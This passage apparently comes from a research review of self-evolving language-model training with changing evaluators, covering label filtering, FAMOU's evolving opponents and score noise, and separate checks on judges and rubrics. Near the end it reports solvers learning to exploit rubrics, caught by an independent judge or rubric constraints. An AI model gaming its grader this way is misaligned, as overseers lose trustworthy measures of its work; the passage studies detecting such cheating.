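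Wrong labels are one plausible cause. The program trains on problems where the Solver is unsure, and the Solver's most common answer is least reliable on those problems. The filter removes the worst of them. The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 26.3 on general reasoning tests before training, 26.7 after training without the filter, and 31.2 after training with it. Separating the effect of harder problems from that of worse labels requires a generation table that scores each Solver on each set of problems, using answers from outside the loop.

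*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) gives the Challenger human-written examples and mixes human-written problems into the Solver's training. *MM-Zero* (2026) reports that a similar loop for models that also process images was still improving on outside benchmarks after five rounds, so decline in the first few rounds isn't inevitable.

### Too few games and unfamiliar opponents

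Scores from a changing evaluator are harder to interpret if they are also noisy. In *Beyond Static Evaluation*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) used language models to rewrite programs that play capture the flag, with three simulated boats on each side. Their system, FAMOU, adds each new champion to the pool of training opponents. It also doubles the weight of the opponent the champion does worst against.

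To save time, FAMOU first ranks candidate programs on three games per opponent. In preliminary tests, the rank correlation between these scores and scores from 20 to 40 games was 0.11 (p = 0.69). These figures imply a sample of about 15 programs, so the true correlation could be between about −0.4 and 0.6. The result gives no reason to trust three-game scores, though it doesn't prove they are worthless. With five opponents, the standard error of the win rate is about 13 percentage points at three games each and 5 at 20 games each. FAMOU therefore uses 20 games per opponent to confirm a champion.

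Li and colleagues compared FAMOU with two other systems, ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, that keep the opponents fixed. Each system had three runs with each of two language models. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the average win rates were:

| System | Five opponents used in training | Five opponents never met |
|---|---|---|
| FAMOU | 74% | 62% |
| ShinkaEvolve | 78% | 34% |
| OpenEvolve | 69% | 31% |

ShinkaEvolve looks slightly better than FAMOU against the training opponents but wins far fewer games against unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar opponents were also handwritten programs, which limits how much they could differ from the training opponents. In a 2026 competition against other teams' programs, FAMOU came first with real boats and third in simulation.

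These results support the method as a whole, but they don't show that the changing opponents in particular helped. FAMOU also played more games, because the comparison gave each system the same number of search steps, not the same computing time. Using the other language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Li and colleagues tested versions of FAMOU with one feature removed. Removing the new opponents lowered a combined score of wins and margins by 0.07, and using three games per opponent throughout, without the 20-game check, lowered it by 0.14. But each version was run only once, and the standard deviation between runs of the full system was 0.11, so Li and colleagues are right to call these tests suggestive.

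### Checking the judge separately

Gao and colleagues update the judge in odd-numbered rounds and the solver in even-numbered ones, which makes it easier to tell which update changed the score. They report that their solvers did better on four benchmarks than those from two methods with fixed evaluators, even when those methods used the benchmarks' own evaluators. They normally choose the final versions with a separate set of labelled tasks, but results were similar when they trained for a fixed number of rounds instead, so this selection doesn't seem to explain the gains.

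*DecoEvo* (2026) tests the solver and its evaluator separately, because a better solver doesn't prove that the evaluator has improved. The evaluator writes a rubric, a list of criteria for marking an answer. A separate fixed model then compares these criteria with reference rubrics kept out of training. The main method improved the match by about 12 points over a comparison method, on a measure that penalises both missing and unnecessary criteria. The match got 5 to 6 points worse in a variant that tied the evaluator's updates to the scores, possibly because it dropped criteria on which solvers did badly.

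Comparison with an outside answer can also help detect cheating. The system in *CARE* (2026) adds a constraint to the rubric when it detects that a model is exploiting the rubric. Human annotators checked 200 of these decisions. They agreed with 99.1% when the system had an anchor response to compare with, and 67.1% when it didn't. This audit is a better test of false alarms than of missed cases.

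The amount of outside data can be very small. In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a metric from small programs that each detect one kind of fault. A search evolves the metric to agree with ten reference items, and a second reference set, kept out of the search, serves as a check. Across three kinds of task, a solver trained with this metric improved 88% to 110% as much on held-out tasks as the same solver trained with correct answers, or with the best available rubric where there were no correct answers.

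Ten items are enough to rule out a useless metric but too few to distinguish between good ones. A metric that agrees with the references 80% of the time has a standard error of 13 points on ten items. The items were still essential, because without the safeguards based on them, the evolved metric collapsed into a meaningless detector.

The small reference set didn't prevent all cheating either. When the solvers wrote reports, they learned to exploit the rubric, and an independent judge detected this. Adding a single detector fixed the problem. Another judge, which was given the task, then preferred the new reports to the original ones in 77% of pairs, excluding ties.
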